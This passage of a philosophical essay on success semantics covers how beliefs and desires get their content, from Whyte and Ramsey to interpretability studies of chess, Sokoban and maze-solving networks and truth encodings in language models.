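González de Prado Salas reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is where the frog represents it to be. Its chances also rise if the fly is somewhere in the northern hemisphere, assuming the frog is there too, or slightly to the right of the represented position, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. Choosing the condition that raises the chance most as the content doesn't help. If the frog represents the fly only as somewhere within a region, and aims at the middle, its chances are best when the fly is exactly in the middle, so the chosen content would be more precise than the frog's own state. Its chances are better still if there is no wind and no falling leaf in the way.

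One could confine the test to normal circumstances, in which nothing interferes, but would then have to say which circumstances are normal without relying on what the state is about. If that were possible, Whyte could say that true beliefs guarantee success in normal circumstances, without needing the probabilities.

### Averaging over actions and attempts

Looking at more kinds of action helps by reducing the effect of obstacles and luck peculiar to one action, but it doesn't reduce the effect of those that all the actions share. Suppose the alarm and the merge have the same chances as the report, but each has its own obstacle and its own helpful colleague. Averaged over the three actions, adding "and the network is up" now lowers the difference from 0.72 to 0.63, because the network matters only to the report. Adding "or a colleague is checking reports" still raises it, to 0.76, but with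 seven such actions the figure would drop just below 0.72. If all the actions needed the network, though, each would have the figures in the table, and "log in UTC, and network up" would stay ahead at 0.87 no matter how many actions there were.

A master's thesis from the University of Alberta, *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions*, combines Whyte's approach with Nanay's by applying the probability test to whole sets of beliefs. This suits ordinary beliefs better than Nanay's restriction to simple states. But if there were a shared obstacle that the agent had no belief about, any content that ruled it out would still score higher on the test.

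Training by outcome reward also relies on an average, in this case the mean reward over many attempts. If a correct report earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this mean approaches the overall chance of success, which is 0.756 for the agent as described. An agent that took every log to be an hour ahead would average about 0.25. Training would therefore favour treating the times as UTC, although doing so fails in almost a quarter of attempts. A single network failure or lucky correction hardly changes the average. Training can select one way of acting over another without a guarantee of success or a no-impediment belief.

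But rewards can select a way of acting without fixing the content of S. The mean reward is 0.756 whichever row of the table gives that content. To get the other figures, someone has to sort the attempts by whether a proposed condition held, and the rewards don't determine which condition to use. If the network was up in every attempt, "log in UTC" and "log in UTC, and network up" were true in the same attempts, so averaging could not distinguish them. Averaging also doesn't remove luck that is the same in every attempt. If the colleague had checked every report, both ways of reading the log would have earned 0.9, and the rewards would have carried no information about the log's clock.

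### Lucky success and idle beliefs

In reply to the objection from ordinary luck, Whyte argues that only a true belief would lead to success whatever desires and other true beliefs it is combined with. A false belief may lead to success on one occasion, as it did for the traveller with the fast watch, but it would lead to failure when combined with some other desires and true beliefs.

Hattiangadi points out that this reply depends on true belief guaranteeing success. If actions based on true beliefs also fail sometimes, because of locks and network failures, then both true and false beliefs sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure. They differ only in how often they lead to success, and Whyte would have to say how large that difference must be. The reply also doesn't cover luck that extends to every action the agent could take. If someone would always fix the agent's mistakes about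 the log, acting on further desires would not expose the error.

Mellor and Bradley can say that an action succeeds if and only if the beliefs behind it are true, but they define "success" narrowly. In their example, a passenger would most like to fly first class without paying. Suppose she decides not to pay, expecting an ordinary seat, and the airline upgrades her. She gets what she most wanted, although her belief was false. By their definition her action failed, because it didn't have the result she expected. By Whyte's definition, which concerns the fulfilment of desires, it seems to have succeeded.

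Beliefs that never guide action raise a different problem. Whyte's "would" covers actions that nobody takes, so the theory can appeal to bets, which almost any belief could guide. Someone who believes that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was even could put money on it. But if she wants the money, she succeeds when the bookmaker pays out, which needn't depend on the number of dinosaurs, since the bookmaker doesn't know it. If she wants to bet on the truth, her desire already has the content that we were trying to explain. A belief such as "everything I do will fail" is even harder to handle, because no action based on it could succeed if it were true. Defenders can build the contents of such beliefs from parts that also occur in beliefs that do guide action, as Blackburn does with names. That seems the best response, but it makes the theory's account of idle beliefs depend on its account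 of the others. Mathematical beliefs need separate treatment, since no circumstances could make a mathematical truth false.

### The versions that survive

Whyte's original claim, that the truth of an agent's ordinary beliefs guarantees success, is false unless we count among them no-impediment beliefs, that is, beliefs that nothing will prevent the action from succeeding. With those beliefs included, the claim isn't vacuous, provided that we compare many actions. But it doesn't settle whether a belief's truth condition includes the absence of obstacles that all of those actions share, and Dokic and Engel's appeal to implicit knowledge doesn't settle this either. For beliefs about whether a particular action will succeed, the link between truth and success holds without qualification.

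The probabilistic version is easier to defend for agents that often fail, and it works best when a state contributes to many actions that face different obstacles. Success can then rule out most wrong interpretations of the state, but it can't single out one without some other way to separate what the state is about from what all its uses require. The probabilistic version also still needs an account of what the agent's desires are for.

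## How desires get their content

Ann's behaviour with the tin of tea fits equally well if her belief and desire are both about coffee, so beliefs and desires can't fix each other's content on their own. In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), Whyte tries to avoid this circularity by starting with basic desires, whose content doesn't depend on the content of any belief. He says, roughly, that a basic desire is for whatever ends it in a rewarding way.

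Bertrand Russell had proposed something similar in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). A hungry animal is restless, looks for food, eats, and then settles down. Russell called the result that ends such a cycle of behaviour the cycle's purpose, and said the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. The animal needn't have food in mind, because discomfort is enough to keep it moving.

But a desire can end without the agent getting what it was for. A glass of sour milk or a punch in the stomach can end a desire for food. Wittgenstein also complained more generally that Russell had overlooked the conceptual connection between a desire and its content, as *Ludwig's Punch And Bertie's Comeback* (2020) discusses.

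Whyte deals with the sour milk case by adding reinforcement. Sour milk may end someone's hunger, but it won't make her more likely to drink sour milk the next time she is hungry. Russell had come close to this idea. He noted that an animal falling off a cliff struggles until it lands and then lies still, yet nobody thinks it wanted to land, partly because an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it.

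### Whyte's three stages

Whyte builds up the contents of beliefs and desires in three stages:

1. A basic desire is for an outcome if the desire causes an action that brings the outcome about, the outcome ends the desire, and this makes the desire likelier to cause the same action in future.
2. Whyte's formula, with its "any desire", then gives beliefs their truth conditions.
3. Any other desire is for the outcome that its actions are guaranteed to produce if the beliefs behind them are true.

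Suppose someone wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and eats some. Eating the chocolate ends her desire and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has it. This is reinforcing satisfaction, and it makes the desire a desire for chocolate. In the second stage, her belief that there is chocolate in the fridge gets its truth condition from desires like this one. The third stage covers desires that can't get their content from reinforcement, such as the desire to be cremated or the desire that one's distant descendants prosper. These desires are fulfilled only after the person has died, so their fulfilment can't reinforce her behaviour.

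One worry about the first stage is that people often finish a cup of tea and want more. Whyte answers that the desire for the first cup has ended and the person now has another, for a second cup.

Shojaeenejad's master's thesis explains that, on Whyte's account, the outcome only has to be one that *would* reinforce the behaviour, even if it never does. A person can therefore want something she has never had and never gets. Fred Dretske gave a similar account in 1988, but his relied on what had reinforced the behaviour in the past. If chance produced an exact duplicate of a person a moment ago, the duplicate would have no such past, so it could have desires on Whyte's account but not on Dretske's.

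According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Timothy Schroeder later developed Dretske's idea into a full theory, which holds that desiring something is using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. That theory can't replace Whyte's first stage, because it assumes those representations already have content.

### Two cases with cherries

Whyte himself saw that the first stage gives wrong answers. Suppose that Prema wants some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. Her desire is now fulfilled, but she doesn't know it, so the desire may persist, and nothing she did is reinforced, that is, made more likely in future.

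A desire can also end without being satisfied. Prema wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier than imitation ones, but she can't tell them apart. A shopkeeper sells her imitation cherries. Eating them ends her desire, and the next time she has it she goes back to the same shop. The first-stage rule therefore implies that she wanted real or imitation cherries, and that the shopkeeper gave her what she wanted. The theory that a state means whatever causes it had the same problem with Joan's small fox.

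Whyte's solution is that a basic desire is for whatever would reinforcingly satisfy it under normal conditions. He then has to define "normal". He can't define normal conditions as those in which a desire is satisfied exactly when it is fulfilled, because fulfilment is what he is trying to explain. He also can't choose the most common conditions, because mistakes may be common. If most of the cherries on sale were imitations, Prema would still want real ones.

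He therefore holds that a desire is for an outcome only if that outcome would continue to satisfy the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, Prema would notice the cherries in her bag and would no longer be content with imitations.

However, better perception doesn't help with every case. Shojaeenejad's thesis describes someone who wants cherries but is paralysed, while an outside force puts cherries in her mouth and makes her chew and swallow them. Her desire is fulfilled, but she has taken no action that could become more likely as a result.

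### What counts as better perception?

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that Whyte's appeal to perception is circular. She argued that we have to make assumptions about what a person wants before we can decide what would count as an improvement in their perception.

Howard Nye and Meysam Shojaeenejad partly defend Whyte in their paper on sensory inclinations, published in the same issue of Dialogue as *Canadian Philosophical Association 2024 Prize-Winning Papers* (2024). They point out that "improvement" could simply mean being able to tell more things apart, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's desires.

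But they think Hattiangadi is right about a deeper circularity. If any increase in this ability counts, Whyte has to consider what would satisfy Prema if she could tell subatomic particles apart, which seems to have nothing to do with her desire for cherries. He needs to consider only relevant improvements, such as an ability to tell real cherries from imitations. But to know that this improvement is relevant, he must already know that she wants real cherries.

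Better perception might also change what Prema wants. She may now be happy with cherries of widely varying acidity, but with a finer palate she might want only cherries of one particular acidity. The others would then stop satisfying her, even though they are what she wants now. Whyte would have to exclude improvements that change the desire, and he can't identify those without already knowing what the desire was for. This restated objection looks decisive against his use of perception, because it applies even when we can measure the improvement without knowing anything about Prema's desires.

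### Starting with the agent's own states

Nye and Shojaeenejad give up the appeal to normal conditions and start from different desires. Both of Whyte's cases arise because Prema's satisfaction depends on what she believes about the cherries. They argue that a desire of this kind isn't basic enough to start from.

They begin instead with sensory inclinations, the urges, likes and dislikes that accompany itches, hunger, thirst, pleasure and pain. These are directed at the agent's own internal states, such as experiencing a cherry-like taste. An inclination is for a particular internal state if reaching that state would end the inclination in a way that reinforces whatever the agent did to reach it.

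Imitation cherries now cause no difficulty, because they produce the taste and so fulfil the inclination. The cherries in the handbag produce no taste, so they neither fulfil nor satisfy it. None of this depends on beliefs. An infant or a vole can have the inclination without any belief about what it is tasting. Shojaeenejad's thesis adds that someone might even bet that an action wouldn't produce the taste, and still become more likely to repeat the action if it did.

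The thesis also has an answer to the force-feeding case. If the paralysed person could have done something to bring about the taste, such as pressing a button, the taste would have made her more likely to do it again. The inclination still has a tendency to reinforce behaviour, even if there is no behaviour for it to reinforce.

People can therefore be wrong about their own inclinations. Someone who thinks she craves only real cherries may discover that imitations satisfy the craving just as well. Wittgenstein's complaint was about this kind of result, since she has to learn from experience what she wanted. It would be strange if she had to find out this way that she wanted to be cremated, but finding out this way what she craves seems natural enough.

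The rest of the theory builds on these inclinations in levels:

| State | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory inclination | The internal state that would reinforcingly satisfy it | An inclination to experience a cherry-like taste |
| Level 1 representation | The condition under which the actions it causes would fulfil sensory inclinations | The juice in the fridge has a cherry-like taste |
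| Level 2 motive | The outcome its actions would bring about if the level 1 representations were true | A desire to have a bottle of that juice in the fridge |
| Level 2 representation | The condition under which the actions it causes would fulfil the motives so far | The supermarket sells that brand of juice |

Higher levels repeat the last two steps. The inclinations are for internal states, but level 1 representations can be about things outside the agent, because whether she gets the taste depends on what she puts in her mouth. These representations can also be false, since what looks like a cherry may be a cherry tomato or a painted rock.

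These representations capture little of what things are really like underneath. If a computer gave a brain in a vat the same experiences, the brain's level 1 representations would be about the program. To want real cherries rather than perfect imitations, Prema needs some way to represent what causes her experiences. Nye and Shojaeenejad place this kind of representation at a higher level and leave the details for later, so they haven't yet explained the desire in Whyte's second case.

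A different worry is that experiences may have content of their own. A pain in the arm, for example, may represent damage there. If so, an inclination to be rid of the pain already involves content. Nye and Shojaeenejad suggest that another theory, perhaps one based on causes, could explain what experiences represent. Success semantics could also explain it. The pain and the inclination to end it lead the person to clutch her arm, which may bring relief if the damage is there but not if the pain comes from somewhere else.

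Shojaeenejad's thesis points out that the internal states don't have to be experiences. The reinforcement mechanism only has to respond to them directly, rather than through an outside sign that could be misleading. A system with no experiences could therefore have desires of this sort, though whether a reward in AI training could play the part of these internal states is a separate question.

According to the thesis, what satisfies such a desire is always what the desire is for. But the chain of events that follows from acting on a desire runs inside the body as well as outside it. When Prema eats a cherry, receptors on her tongue respond, nerves carry signals to her brain, she experiences the taste, and some further process reinforces what she did. Several of these events would normally end the desire and reinforce the behaviour, and the definition doesn't tell us which of them the desire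 is for. Choosing the last event before the reinforcement may not help, because if thirst and a craving for cherries both worked through the same final signal, they would count as desires for the same thing.

### Chandler's objection

In *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, Jake Chandler sets aside any problems with basic desires. He argues that Whyte can't extend his account from basic desires to others, such as the desire to be cremated.

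1. By Whyte's third stage, this desire gets its content from the beliefs that it combines with to cause actions, so those beliefs must already have truth conditions.
2. By the second stage, a belief gets its truth condition from *all* the desires that it would combine with to cause actions, so those desires must already have content.
3. The desire to be cremated is one of those desires.
4. The desire therefore needs its content before the beliefs have theirs, and the beliefs need theirs before the desire has its own. Neither can come first.

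Some beliefs may combine only with basic desires, and the second stage can give these beliefs truth conditions. But they can't give content to the desire to be cremated, because they don't combine with it.

Chandler also doubts the third stage itself, because actions based on true beliefs have many effects that the agent doesn't care about. For example, going to the fridge for chocolate lets out cold air. Comparing different actions would remove the cold air from the desire's content, but not an effect they all share, such as leaving less chocolate for everyone else.

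A defender of Whyte can question step 2. If an agent's basic desires already narrow a belief down to one truth condition, her other desires aren't needed to fix it. The levels in Shojaeenejad's thesis work this way. Level 1 beliefs get their content only from immediate desires, the thesis's name for desires like sensory inclinations, and this restriction avoids Chandler's circle. The thesis also replaces the guarantee of success with a higher probability of success, but that change alone wouldn't avoid the circle. If a belief's content still depended on how it affected the chances of fulfilling *every* desire, the proof would still work.

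The restriction creates a problem, as another example with Prema shows. When she craves the taste of cherries, a certain belief leads her to eat from a bowl. If only the craving is considered, the belief is true if the fruit in the bowl has a cherry-like taste. The same belief, combined with her wish to give a guest real cherries, leads her to offer him the bowl. According to the third stage, she wishes for whatever offering the bowl would achieve if the belief were true, which is that the guest gets fruit with a cherry-like taste. The theory therefore treats her wish for real cherries as a wish for something that tastes like them. A further belief about real cherries could correct this, but then the theory has to explain how that belief gets its content.

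The other response to Chandler's proof is to assign all the contents at once, accepting any assignment that satisfies Whyte's three principles together. The proof then no longer applies, because no content has to be assigned before the others. In a thesis, Shojaeenejad objects that the principles about belief and desire in stages two and three are too weak by themselves, and don't even determine which states are beliefs and which are desires. Adding basic desires helps, just as the server agent's goal of ringing a bell at noon UTC ruled out the shifted reading of its clocks.

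But basic desires may not help enough. Suppose a woman who wants to be cremated signs a form to arrange it. An interpreter could swap cremation and burial throughout her beliefs and desires, just as he could swap tea and coffee in Ann's. Her basic desires for tastes and relief from pain are the same on both interpretations, so they can't show which is right.

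## Beliefs in simple agents, from chickens to game-playing programs

A wish to be cremated is hard to interpret using success semantics because so little of what a person feels or does relates to it. A chicken has no such wishes, and getting what it wants reinforces most of its few desires, so its states should be easier to interpret this way than a person's. But a simple agent's behaviour can be so limited that it is unclear whether the agent has beliefs and desires or only responses that an observer can describe in those terms.

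### States that guide action directly

Nanay thinks success semantics fails for beliefs but works for simpler states, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent roughly where it is, how big it is and how heavy it is, or she wouldn't know where to reach, how wide to open her hand or how hard to lift. Her pragmatic representation is the state that comes immediately before the action and attributes these properties to the apple.

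To argue that these states aren't beliefs, he describes a science-museum demonstration. A visitor puts on goggles that shift everything she sees to the left, and throws a basketball at a basket. She misses at first, but after several attempts she scores. Then she takes the goggles off and starts missing again, until practice restores her aim. During this second round of practice, she sees the basket where it is and believes it is there. Only the state guiding her throw changes. If that state were a belief based on her other beliefs about the basket, it would have stayed the same, as those beliefs did.

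She may also gain a belief, such as "I must aim further to the left", but beliefs of this kind don't seem to guide the throw, because visitors know what the goggles do and still miss.

For Nanay, the content of a pragmatic representation is the condition that makes the action more likely to succeed whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Correctly representing an apple's position helps an agent grasp it however confused she is about other things, whereas a true belief that the cookies are in the cupboard doesn't help someone who thinks the cupboard is in the garage. So unlike Papineau, Nanay doesn't need to solve for all the agent's beliefs at once. Obstacles and flukes that affect every attempt are still a problem.

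The restriction also leaves a lot out. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. Nanay accepts that the same pragmatic representation would guide her hand whichever name she had in mind, because it represents where the man's face is, not who he is. His theory doesn't explain how she can have beliefs about Cary Grant.

In *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, Foxall and Pinheiro (2022) doubt that psychologists could discover the content of such a state without relying on what people say they believe. This seems too pessimistic, since an experimenter can move the basket or distort the view and see which throws go in. Their example of a robot that can grasp a cup is harder to answer. Either the robot doesn't act, or it has representations of the kind Nanay describes, or action doesn't require them, and Nanay's theory doesn't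 settle which.

### Thermostats, bacteria and Ramsey's chicken

José Luis Bermúdez discussed success semantics for animals in *Thinking without Words* (2003). As Foxall and Pinheiro quote him, he takes Ramsey's talk of useful beliefs to be about satisfying desires. If an animal can't report its beliefs, an experimenter can still suppose that it has a particular desire and belief, then test whether it acts accordingly and whether the action gets it what it seems to want. According to Nanay, Bermúdez is less negative about applying the theory to animal beliefs than to human ones.

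The same method gives odd results for a thermostat. Suppose its dial is at 20°C but it turns the heating on only when the room falls to 18°C. Perhaps it wants 20°C and overestimates the temperature by two degrees, or it wants 18°C and measures correctly. Turning the dial to 22°C doesn't settle the matter, because the heating then comes on at 20°C and both descriptions still fit. The numbers on the dial support the first description, but they reflect the manufacturer's intentions.

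Bacteria are a slightly better example. Some in northern waters contain magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's field, so that they swim down, away from oxygen that would harm them. A magnet can make them swim up instead. If success means reaching water with less oxygen, the state that steers them is about where such water lies, and the magnet makes it false. However, this notion of success comes from what bacteria need to survive, not from any desire. The state also does only one thing, so calling it a command to swim in a certain direction would explain the behaviour equally well.

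Ramsey was willing to call his chicken's state a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. But if the chicken just dislikes the taste, avoiding them succeeds as long as they taste bad, whether or not they are poisonous. To treat the state as a belief about caterpillars, and not just a habit of avoiding them, we would want it to affect the chicken's behaviour differently when its needs change. A starving chicken might eat caterpillars it took to be unpleasant but not ones it took to be deadly. Whyte's phrase "any desire" already implies this requirement, since it presupposes that the same belief can combine with different desires.

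### Two doors

Suppose a rat always chooses door A over door B. An observer could say that it wants food and believes there is food behind A, or that it wants an electric shock and believes there is a shock behind A. As with Ann's tea and coffee, both descriptions satisfy Ramsey's principle. If the rat has only this one goal, nothing else it does can rule out either description.

Now suppose the rat wants to find food at some times and to avoid a shock at others. It is certain that there is food behind one door and a shock behind one door, possibly the same one.

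| What the rat believes | Choice when it wants food | Choice when avoiding a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Food behind A, shock behind A | A | B |
| Food behind A, shock behind B | A | A |
| Food behind B, shock behind A | B | B |
| Food behind B, shock behind B | B | A |

Each belief leads to a different pair of choices, so an observer can infer the belief from the choices, but only if they know which goal the rat has each time. If the rat chooses A to get food and B to avoid a shock, it believes that the food and the shock are both behind A. An observer who mixed up the two goals would conclude that the rat believes both are behind B.

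Reinforcement can help identify a living rat's goals. Food ends the rat's hunger and makes it more likely to return to that door when it is next hungry, whereas a shock does neither. Adding goals therefore removes the ambiguity about belief once something else has fixed the goals.

### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

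The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability p, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where δ is its failure rate. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof needs only a small set of them.

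Given these assumptions, someone who knows the agent's policy can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 21, and 0.05 at depth 201. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 201 is at most about 0.14.

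The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a hatch 30% of the time. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- Pull the left lever now, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open at most k times.
- Pull the right lever now, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open more than k times.

The agent can't control how often the hatch opens, so it should pull the lever for the more likely result. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so when k is 2 it should pull the right-hand lever. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when k is 3 it should pull the left-hand one. An observer who raises k from zero and sees the agent switch levers at 3 can estimate the probability as (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. With a hundred presses, the switch would come at 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. A less capable agent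 may switch at the wrong k, but in the ten-press case this requires a failure rate of at least 0.38.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't encode anything about the probabilities. Its choices show which action it treats as best, but the same choices would be optimal if every action worked 1% of the time, or if every action worked 99% of the time. The rat's choice between two doors revealed more only because the rat was certain that the food was behind exactly one of them.

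To test their method, Richens and colleagues built an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned about it from records of random behaviour, and the extraction procedure saw only what the agents chose. These were the average errors in the estimated probabilities:

| Depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
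| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made little difference to agents with little experience, presumably because their models were poor. The method still worked fairly well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, but it doesn't show that pursuing goals creates one.

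Other researchers have since weakened the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal must fail badly at some sufficiently deep goal. Their own guarantee covers one transition at a time, so an agent that performs well on goals involving a website's login page must model the login step accurately, even if it is wrong about the rest of the site.

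For success semantics, the theorem confirms that an agent's success across many goals can reveal a detailed model of the world. But the method takes the agent's utility as given and infers the model from the agent's behaviour, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. If an interpreter swapped food and shocks in the goals, the method would return a model with the same swap.

The theorem also recovers how the environment really works, so it leaves little room for false belief. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for an agent that does well by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This variant is closer to what success semantics needs, but it assumes that the agent has a model. Neither version shows that the agent uses the model to plan.

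### Looking inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses such information. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

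For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly and copied the network's activations for one square from the altered position into the original. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would land (the rook's square in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple classifier could also identify the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

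The network therefore has a state that carries information about a later move and affects its choice of the first one. Under success semantics, this state could mean "the rook can give mate there", since the sacrifice works only if that is true. But because the network has a single goal, its moves are also consistent with a perverse interpretation, on which it wants to lose and believes that giving checkmate loses the game.

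The state doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer of the network but not in its final output. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97.0% of these puzzles the part of the network that predicts the result rated the position after the winning move higher. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safer play, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of cases. On Whyte's theory, the overridden state can still have a truth condition, because acting on it *would* succeed. Nanay's theory doesn't seem to cover this state, because it isn't what immediately guides the move.

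Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards over 250 million steps, without an explicit model of the game. They trained classifiers to read from the network, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the next box would leave it.

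They then altered these states in levels that offered a short route and a long one. On 200 levels where the player could walk either route, changing the network's final layer made it take the long one 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. On another 200 levels, where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

These states guide the network's behaviour, but they are about what the player will do, so they resemble intentions more than beliefs. A belief would be about something like whether the route is clear, and an intention to take the route could fail if that belief were false.

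### The cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

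They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split. They concluded that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances.

In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the junction changed 40% of the time, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network towards a spot with no cheese.

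The cheese-tracking channels are a good candidate for a belief about where the cheese is. They can be wrong, and when they are, the network often goes to the wrong place. But the network doesn't always go where they point, so we can't interpret them by assuming that it always wants cheese.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how training could have separated the goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level mostly runs to the end and ignores a coin placed elsewhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level during training,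 the agent then went for the coin wherever it was.

Varying the goal revealed the belief in the case of the two doors, and varying the environment in CoinRun separated two goals that had always led to the same place. Richens and colleagues likewise point out that, mathematically, fully identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour requires several environments, and fully identifying its model requires several goals.

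### Butlin's conditions for agency

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what makes something an agent in the most basic sense and gives two conditions. First, the system must respond selectively to its inputs as a result of learning. Second, that learning must take account of how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and work to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode.

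A thermostat hasn't learned anything, so it isn't an agent. An image classifier has learned, but the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin contrasts the classifier with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. DQN can learn to make a move that earns nothing now but leads to points later. The Sokoban and maze networks meet his conditions for agency for the same reason, and he counts such systems as agents even after their training has stopped.

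Leela is harder to classify. Its network is trained to imitate the moves that the search favors, and Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it merely learns to copy one. But the network also guides the search, and part of the network learns from the results of games played using both. The network and search together are therefore a better candidate for an agent than the network alone.

An agent in this sense doesn't need separable beliefs and desires. DQN learned each game separately, with one score to increase, so its moves alone can't rule out that it wants a low score and is wrong about what lowers it. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons, which brings them closer to having beliefs that could serve more than one goal.

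Butlin also holds that learning can give a system its goals. This would count against the low-score interpretation, because DQN's learning worked to raise the score. The maze network's training history is less decisive, because the network was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but every rewarded run also ended in the top-right part of the maze.

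## What text prediction fixes on its own

The chess, Sokoban and maze networks all chose moves, and each move changed what they faced next. A base model, trained only to predict text, just assigns probabilities to the next token. In training, those probabilities don't affect what comes next, because the text is already written, so the model fails Butlin's second condition for agency. But if a low loss can stand in for a satisfied desire, success semantics ties the content of the model's states to whatever makes its predictions succeed.

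### An accurate prediction of a false sentence

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which means roughly that no consistent and usable set of axioms settles every question about whole numbers. The logician Giuseppe Peano did not prove this. Imagine a corpus in which many writers confuse the two men. It contains 100 passages that begin "The man who proved arithmetic incomplete was", and the next word is "Peano" in 80 of them and "Gödel" in 20. If each name is one token, these are the average losses for three ways of predicting it:

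| Probability of "Peano" | Probability of "Gödel" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |

The model that strongly favours the right man has more than three times the loss of the model that matches the writers.

Suppose a state inside the model makes it give "Peano" a probability of 0.8. That isn't a full belief, so Dokic and Engel would ask what would guarantee success if the model were certain. Success would be guaranteed if the passage continued with "Peano". Once the passage is fixed, it makes no difference who proved the theorem. The state's truth condition is therefore about the text, and on that reading the state is usually true.

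Even if a base model does more than count names, successful prediction doesn't settle whether its states are about the facts or about what careful writers say. The model might have one state for the fact and another for the kind of writer, and predict "Gödel" only when the writer seems careful. The first state could then mean "Gödel proved it", and the second "this writer gets such things right". If both are true, the prediction succeeds. But it also succeeds if the states mean "careful writers credit Gödel" and "this is a careful writer", and both are true. The server agent's clocks also had two possible readings. A goal about UTC itself settled which one was right, but a base model has no goal about anything except text.

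There is some evidence that models do contain a state of the first kind. Researchers have repeatedly found directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of how prediction could produce them. Each of their artificial texts makes two statements, for example about the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both have random endings. A model that can tell whether the first is correct can predict the second better. When there are very many possible endings, this lowers the loss on the second ending by

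H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

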